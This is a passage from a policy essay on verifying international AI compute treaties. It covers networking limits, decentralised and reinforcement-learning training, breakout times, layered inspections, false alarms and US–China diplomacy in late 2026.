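By the same arithmetic, a treaty could not safely rely on slow internet connections to keep small unmonitored sites from training a model together. Sixty sites with sixteen H100s each would need about a month of computation, and exchanging data at 100 Mb/s would add at most nine days. Governments can slow the links between declared pods to 1 Mb/s, but they could hardly do the same to the public internet.

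These times cover only the data each site sends. In Covenant's system, every participant also downloads everyone else's update. With sixty sites, each would download about 655 GB per exchange, nearly as much as an uncompressed gradient. Achieving the short times at 100 Mb/s would therefore require compressing the combined update too, probably with some further loss of quality. Lidin and colleagues didn't describe doing that, so a limit at internet speeds may be more effective than the table suggests.

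In Rahman's simulations, small sites could pass existing thresholds at extra cost. Rahman recommends countermeasures such as chip tracking, memory thresholds for clusters and whistleblowing. These look more promising than a cap on internet speed because they would still work if compression improved.

### Are networking restrictions losing their value?

Kryś and colleagues argue that some kinds of interconnect may now matter much less, because low-communication methods let groups of chips synchronise up to 500 times less often. They expect this to make it easier to avoid a training threshold by splitting a large run among several cloud providers. They also think that work on customer checks and workload monitoring is moving too slowly to prevent this kind of evasion.

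Despite this worry, Kryś and colleagues expect controls on computing power, including export controls, to remain relevant for the foreseeable future. They give the usual reason, that low-communication training changes how chips can be combined but doesn't reduce the number a run needs. Companies and countries with the most chips keep their advantage, and they can adopt any useful new method themselves.

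This is a good defence of capacity caps and chip registries, but it does little to support networking limits, which are supposed to keep an owner from combining chips. Kryś and colleagues suggest giving more weight in export controls to links inside servers and to memory speed. DeepSeek's success with the H800 is a reason for caution about relying on limits to those links.

A better argument for networking limits is that a strict limit still has some margin. Scher and Thiergart's 1 Mb/s limit already accounts for a 10,000-fold reduction in traffic, while Covenant achieved a 2,200-fold reduction. With Covenant's reduction, the limit would make a run on a cluster like Meta's about 480 times slower, instead of 100 times slower with the full 10,000-fold reduction.

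But better training methods could eliminate this margin. If they needed 100,000 times less traffic than ordinary training, the minimum sending time at 1 Mb/s would fall from six months to 19 days. Negotiators could not simply lower the limit, because text inference on a modern pod already needs more than 1 Mb/s. The draft treaty's ban on research into better training methods would come late, since much of the work on low-communication training is already public.

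Nobody knows how far gradients can be compressed. Clymer argues in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* that a gradient can't contain more information than the data that produced it. In the Llama example, the text for one step takes up about 34 MB, so in principle the gradient could be compressed by a factor of about 24,000. But turning the text back into a gradient requires the computation that the groups were trying to share. Much stronger compression is therefore conceivable, but Clymer's argument doesn't show that it is practical.

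### Reinforcement learning

The runs described so far are pretraining, in which a new model learns from a huge body of text. Companies then improve the model, and much of that later work needs less communication. Kryś and colleagues consider this work particularly well suited to scattered chips.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, such as solving mathematical problems or writing software, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Producing the attempts (inference) takes fewer operations per token than learning from them, but according to Epoch AI it uses more chip time, because the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory.

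Developers can also generate many more attempts than they train the model on. For INTELLECT-2, which Epoch AI called the largest decentralised reinforcement-learning run to date, Prime Intellect discarded groups of attempts that gave the model nothing to learn from. The chips that generated attempts provided four times as much computing as those that updated the model, so about 80% of the run's computing was inference.

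A networking limit constrains this kind of training less because generating attempts and updating the model can happen in different places. The attempts are mostly text, so the pods that generate them send out little more data than pods serving customers. The chips that update the model still exchange gradients, but if few enough chips are needed, they can all sit in one pod with fast links. The main load on the slow links between pods comes from sending new parameters to the pods that generate attempts.

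That delivery can take a long time. The table shows how long it takes to send one full set of parameters, at 2 bytes per parameter, for a model the size of INTELLECT-2 and for Llama.

| Model | At 100 Mb/s | At 1 Mb/s |
|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters (64 GB) | 85 minutes | 6 days |
| 405 billion parameters (810 GB) | 18 hours | 75 days |

Clymer says that developers usually deliver new parameters every few minutes, but doubts that a delay of a few hours would do much harm. Updates are already less frequent for long tasks, because attempts take longer to produce. Epoch AI notes that developers also often generate attempts with parameters that are two to five updates old, so that chips don't have to wait for each delivery. A delay of 75 days would probably do much more harm. But if changes to Llama's parameters compressed as well as Covenant's updates did, sending them at 1 Mb/s would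 take about a day. Covenant's results come from pretraining and don't show whether such compression would work for reinforcement learning.

The exception that lets operators load models could also allow reinforcement learning, even if it covered only incoming data. That restriction would still obstruct pretraining, but reinforcement learning only requires pods to receive large sets of new parameters and send back text. If each pod could load a model once every 48 hours, a violator could deliver new parameters about 180 times a year. This is hundreds of times less often than usual, but it might be enough for some purposes.

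Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest checking incoming models, which would be more effective than a stricter schedule. Every update changes a model's parameters, so a verifier who compared each model with a list of approved ones would notice a new version.

Clymer concludes that the networking restrictions prototyped so far would hardly slow reinforcement learning. He thinks a verifier would need at least one stronger check, such as accounting for more than 95% of the computing in inference servers, erasing the servers' memory every few minutes, or re-running outputs so accurately that less than 0.01% of the traffic could hide anything else. He guesses that developers would need at least a year to find ways around such checks, unless AI systems were speeding up the research.

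Erasing memory that often looks impractical. Clymer himself has doubts about the idea, and Cankaya's similar memory check would take tens of minutes each time. In a later note, Clymer became more hopeful about the other approaches and expected prototypes of some stronger checks within months.

It is also unclear how much a violator would gain. Kryś and colleagues cite an evaluation in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to perform worse than the model it started from. The cause might be the decentralised method or reinforcement learning more generally.

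### Fine-tuning a small part of a model

A developer can also fine-tune a model by changing only a small fraction of its parameters. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method, the developer keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones, so only the added parameters have gradients to exchange.

If the parameters being trained amount to 1% of Llama's size, each gradient takes up 8.1 GB instead of 810 GB. Sending it takes 11 minutes at 100 Mb/s and 18 hours at 1 Mb/s. Exchanging gradients at every step would still be slow under a strict limit, though less frequent exchanges or further compression could help. Epoch AI mentions one compression method, CocktailSGD, which combines quantisation and sparsification. Researchers tested it by fine-tuning models with up to 20 billion parameters.

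Often the developer wouldn't need to exchange anything. Training all of Llama's parameters takes about 6.5 terabytes of memory. Training only 1% of them takes around 0.9 terabytes plus working space, because the fixed parameters need no gradients or running averages, and sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes. Computation falls by much less, roughly a third, since the corrections still have to pass back through the fixed layers. Most of the work would therefore still count toward a limit on total FLOP, if inspectors could see it.

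Even fine-tuning all of a model's parameters can take little computation. After pretraining Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues turned it into a chatbot by fine-tuning it on 14.8 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, this took about 6.4 × 10^21 FLOP. Sixteen H100s could do this in twelve days at 40% utilisation, without reaching the draft treaty's reporting threshold.

Fine-tuning can be a small share of training, and in the Covenant project it used about 1.3% of the total FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used 3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3 and 4 × 10^24 for R1, which suggests that training after V3, including reinforcement learning, accounted for a quarter of R1's total. But both estimates are heavily rounded, so the true share could be anywhere from almost nothing to over 40%.

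None of these figures shows how the largest AI companies divided their training between pretraining and reinforcement learning in 2025 and 2026. If reinforcement learning made up a larger share, more of the training needed for a capable model could be done under a networking limit. A new base model would still require pretraining, but a government that remains under a treaty's limits could already have a strong model to start from.

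## Could rival states rely on these checks?

A government weighing such a treaty would have to assume that its rival already has a strong model, plenty of chips and engineers who know how to link them. It would want to know how many chips the rival has and whether they are still separated. It would also need to learn of a violation in time to respond, and the breakout time determines how long it has.

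### How long a breakout would take

Breakout time has two parts:

breakout time = time to undo the limits + training FLOP / (number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation)

Suppose a state owns 100,000 H100s in isolated pods and reconnects them at full speed. At 40% utilisation, the chips would perform about 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The table shows the second part of the formula for this state and for others with more or fewer chips.

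| Linked H100s | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days |

Seven hours is a worst case. With Llama's model and batch size, the run takes about 25,700 steps, so the chips would have to complete one every second, while Meta's took 6.2 seconds per step. Freshly rewired equipment would also fail often. But a cautious rival would still plan for a run of a day or two at most, which is hardly easier to deal with.

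These times determine how often inspectors have to visit. If unannounced visits come at random, the chance that at least one falls during the run is:

chance of a visit = 1 − e^(−length of run / average interval between visits)

For a 95% chance that at least one visit falls within a run, the average time between visits can be no more than a third of the run's length. A 29-day run to 10^26 FLOP therefore requires a visit about every ten days. If governments need two weeks to agree on a response, only visits in the first 15 days are useful, so inspectors have to come every five days. A seven-hour run would require a visit every 2.3 hours, which in practice means live monitoring or inspectors permanently on site. If the pods stay isolated, however, each pod of 128 H100s needs seven and a half months to reach 10^24 FLOP, and a visit every 76 days is enough.

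Live monitoring detects a training run sooner but doesn't make the run take longer. If an alarm sounds in the first minute of a seven-hour run on 100,000 linked H100s, governments have about seven hours to hear the accused state's explanation, consult allies and act. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, it can take five days for challenge inspectors to enter a site, which is long enough to complete that run seventeen times. With a threshold as low as 10^24 FLOP, most of the protection has to come from limits that take a long time to undo.

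### Reversible and permanent limits

Limits in cables and network cards may be quick to undo. The 100,000 H100s would make up about 780 pods. If a team needs four hours to remove one pod's limiter and connect fast cables, fifty teams working around the clock would finish in about two and a half days. This delay would raise the breakout time from seven hours to nearly three days for 10^24 FLOP, but only from 29 days to 32 for 10^26 FLOP.

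Limits built into chips would last longer. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes a proposal that more than two dozen researchers published in October 2026. Under the proposal, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new models, perhaps for ten years, and instead make "inference-only" chips, which lack some of the operations that training needs. A government that left the treaty would have to restart production of training chips before it could add to its training capacity.

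Ending production of training chips would not remove the ones that already exist. With reinforcement learning, a violator might also get more training out of those chips by generating attempts on inference-only chips and saving the training chips for updating the model.

Reversible limits are easier to adjust and easier to accept, since a government that regrets the treaty hasn't ruined its own hardware. They also let an honest state respond to cheating. If one side has secretly kept 50,000 unrestricted chips, the other can reconnect its own within days, whereas under permanent limits it would fall behind. But this is dangerous in a crisis, because each side would know that the other could reconnect within days and might decide to reconnect first.

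A sensible first treaty would probably use limits that governments can undo, but only slowly and visibly. For example, the parties could keep the fast switches in a depot under joint guard. Retrieving them would then take weeks, and everyone would notice. Permanent limits would make more sense after several years of inspections had given both sides some confidence that few chips were missing.

### Six layers of evidence

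No single check is reliable enough for a decision this important, so most proposals combine several. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six "layers", each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own.

| Layer | What it examines | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what each chip has run | Flaws or hidden functions in chips that the verifier didn't make |
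| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip |
| Analog sensors | Power draw, temperature and similar signals | Wide margins of error |
| Whistleblower programs | Reports from employees | A small, loyal team may not talk |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in employees' answers | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agents, intercepted messages and hacked computers | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

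The layers are meant to verify rules on models, data and code in projects that use thousands of chips for months. Verifying a capacity cap requires only part of that, mainly evidence that a state has no undeclared clusters. Verifying a networking limit also requires evidence that nobody is secretly using declared clusters for something else. Baker and colleagues don't claim that their layers would reliably catch small projects, so a limit of sixteen H100s is largely outside the layers' scope.

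They also point out that a cheater will choose the route least likely to be discovered. If inspectors would detect 99% of violations at declared sites but only 40% of hidden clusters, a rational violator would build a hidden cluster, so the treaty's real detection rate is about 40%. Better taps at declared sites wouldn't change that figure.

How much the layers add depends on whether they fail for the same reasons. Suppose each of the six has a 50% chance of missing a hidden cluster. If their failures are independent, the chance that all six miss it is 0.5^6, or 1.6%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the violator has found a hiding place that defeats every layer at once. To keep each layer's overall miss rate at 50%, its miss rate in the remaining cases must be 37.5%. The chance that all six fail is then:

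0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375^6 = 20.2%

Each layer is as good as before, but the violator's chance of escaping has risen from about one in sixty to one in five. A seventh layer with the same blind spot would hardly help, because the chance can't fall below one in five.

Baker and colleagues call their layers "largely independent", which seems more accurate for declared sites than for hidden ones. Taps and sensors only work where they have been installed, so at a hidden site both layers would depend on tracking chips from the factory or on servers that cannot run without permission. Whistleblowing and interviews can both fail if the violator employs only a few trusted people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini, but Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number of people AI projects need.

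Tampering with a chip or bypassing a network tap requires people, any of whom could become an informant. A violator that puts more effort into defeating the technical checks may therefore run a greater risk of being exposed by human sources.

### False alarms

Extra layers also produce more false alarms. Suppose each layer wrongly flags 2% of honest sites a year, and the treaty covers 500 sites. With six independent layers, about 57 honest sites would set off at least one alarm every year. If inspectors acted only when at least two layers flagged the same site, that number would fall to about three, but they would also miss more violations. If each layer catches half of all violations, the chance of detecting one would fall from 98% to 89%.

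When evidence is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier first ask for clarification, then investigate more closely, use more intrusive checks in one place, demand a temporary pause at the cluster, and finally impose partial penalties. A 29-day breakout leaves time for most of these steps, but a seven-hour breakout doesn't. A treaty with short breakout times would have to put the pause first, and honest operators would sometimes lose a day's work because of a faulty sensor. Governments might accept that if the rules compensated the operator and limited how often a rival could demand a pause.

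### How soon the checks could be ready

Published estimates range from "immediately" to several years, but they describe different checks.

| Check | How soon it could be ready | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Immediately, with access to the sites | Scher and Thiergart |
| Whistleblower programs and interviews | After relatively little preparation | Baker and colleagues |
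| Networking limits around pods | After minor changes to existing technology | Scher and Thiergart |
| One type of secure processor attached to each AI chip | Under two years to design and test, then time to install | Scher and Thiergart |
| Checks on AI work in data centers | Within a few years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |
| Chip features, taps and sensors that withstand a state | After substantial progress in research and infrastructure | Baker and colleagues |

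The secure processor in the fourth row could save copies of a chip's memory or control which other chips that chip communicates with. The processor would sit inside a case that destroys the chip if someone opens it.

The main disagreement is about how much access a state would allow. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will and argue that on-site inspectors can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. They still expect most of the methods they review to need years of research. Baker and colleagues want checks that reveal almost nothing about a rival's models, which rules out many of the simple substitutes. They note that Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in the relevant kind of security features, counting both its own and AMD's. If the security features in existing AI chips could not be fixed, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost about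 $120 billion.

Verifying a capacity cap and a networking limit requires less new technology than verifying rules about what a model may learn or do, which is an advantage if a treaty is needed soon. But the estimated development times assume that someone funds the work, and parts of the tap technology are already not on track.

### Secrets, sovereignty and the choice of inspectors

Any of these methods would require a state to give up some secrecy. Baker and colleagues consider a list of data centers much less sensitive than an account of the work inside them, because an adversary can't use a data center's address to build a model. The list could still help an enemy choose targets. The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same risk and still told each other where their nuclear bases were.

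The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would initially give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips. Companies are meanwhile making access harder. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters to prevent theft and has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Under the treaty, it would have to open those clusters to people who might work for a foreign intelligence service. Host representatives accompany nuclear inspectors at all times, and a data center could also escort inspectors and cover equipment irrelevant to the count. Military sites would be harder to inspect because few governments would let a rival count the processors in a classified facility, but exempting those sites would make them the obvious place to hide chips.

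Inspectors could come from the rival state, as they did under the American-Soviet agreements, or from an international body such as the IAEA. A rival's inspectors have the strongest motive both to find violations and to spy. An international body looks more neutral, but it has no intelligence service and often learns of violations from its members. The draft by Scher and colleagues combines the two approaches. It has a technical body coordinate inspections and also supports independent checks by the United States and China.

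Baker and colleagues suggest that countries with weak intelligence services could rely on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States. This would guard against cheating by one of them but offer little protection if both preferred to ignore the limits, so a third country would have reason to want its own inspectors to take part.

### Who may change the numbers

Better training methods also shorten the breakout time. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a model that takes 29 days to train on 100,000 H100s today would take ten days next year and three days the year after. By then, the average interval between random visits would have to shrink from ten days to about one.

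Someone therefore needs the power to revise the limits. In the draft treaty, an Executive Council that begins with only the United States and China would govern the agreement, partly because a small group can act quickly. But either country could block a lasting change, and the old limit would then stay in force and become increasingly lax. Negotiators could instead write an automatic yearly reduction into the treaty and require both countries to agree to stop it. If progress slowed, however, the scheduled reductions could restrict lawful users for no reason.

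Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit can last indefinitely. They see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced systems while governments prepare defences, and would slow chip production only if those preparations needed more time. On that view, a cap that works for five years isn't a failure if governments use that time to prepare.

### Objections to caps

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports slowing AI development, but he wrote on 30 November 2026 that stopping or pausing it is "both infeasible and undesirable". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes his reasons: he thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

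Amodei's objection applies most directly to the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, which amounts to a halt. It is weaker against a higher cap that slows the largest projects. The worry about authoritarian states is also an argument for verification, since inspections are meant to show whether such a state is secretly continuing. Representative Greg Casar criticised Amodei and called instead for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. Such a ban would need at least as much checking as a cap.

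Other critics would rather limit AI capability than hardware, as OpenAI's leaders propose. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for such limits on 22 November but didn't say what the initial limit should be or when it might take effect, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. A capability limit would target the danger more closely, but it would not remove the need to find chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that a developer can evade almost any restriction on AI research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored computers. He wants companies to report how they divide their computing between research and customers, and outside auditors to check the reports. An inventory of chips would make those audits much more convincing.

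The belief that the leading country should keep going may be the biggest obstacle. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States was ahead and "must stay ahead", and that President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". (SI, for "super intelligence", is the administration's name for AI.) Better inspections can't overcome this objection, because a government that expects to win gains little from proof that its rival has stopped too. It might change its mind if it began to doubt that it could control the AI it was building.

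Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which learn from the outputs of American models and could steal American companies' methods. If so, the United States would lose less of its lead under domestic limits than critics fear, and American regulators could test the checks at home before asking China to accept them. The size of this effect is uncertain, and it would shrink as Chinese developers did more of their own research.

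Verification could also be abused. Baker and colleagues warn that it could hinder innovation and concentrate information and power, especially if the device that checks a chip can also disable it. They would restrict checks to large-scale computing and require several parties to approve any enforcement through the hardware. Those safeguards suit a cap of 100,000 chips much better than a cap of sixteen, which would bring inspectors into many small organisations.

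### The diplomatic position in December 2026

Governments and companies were discussing a slowdown by the end of 2026, but their main public commitments didn't include capacity or networking limits. In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, quoted by Lifland and colleagues, over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in late July to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Research on the checks described here would fit that request, but the request doesn't specify any kind of limit.

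The voluntary White House accord of 29 September is further from a treaty and puts no ceiling on anyone's chips or links.

The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI after Xi Jinping visited Washington in September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' descriptions, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence". The two sides would exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again by November, and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither description mentions limits on computing. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published on 11 November by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes Bessent as saying he also expected the two countries to share practices for testing advanced models before release.

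Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. The agreement would be hard to verify, but it doesn't require either side to give up any chips. VOA reports that Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" at the summit, while Frudd reports that he later said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations" for safety. He gave no numerical limit or means of inspection in either remark.

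The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. The United States was therefore trying to limit China's computing capacity without accepting a limit of its own.

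The incident channel is the most practical result so far. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree on when to notify each other. A treaty with a breakout time of days would need a similar channel to resolve false alarms. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can support.
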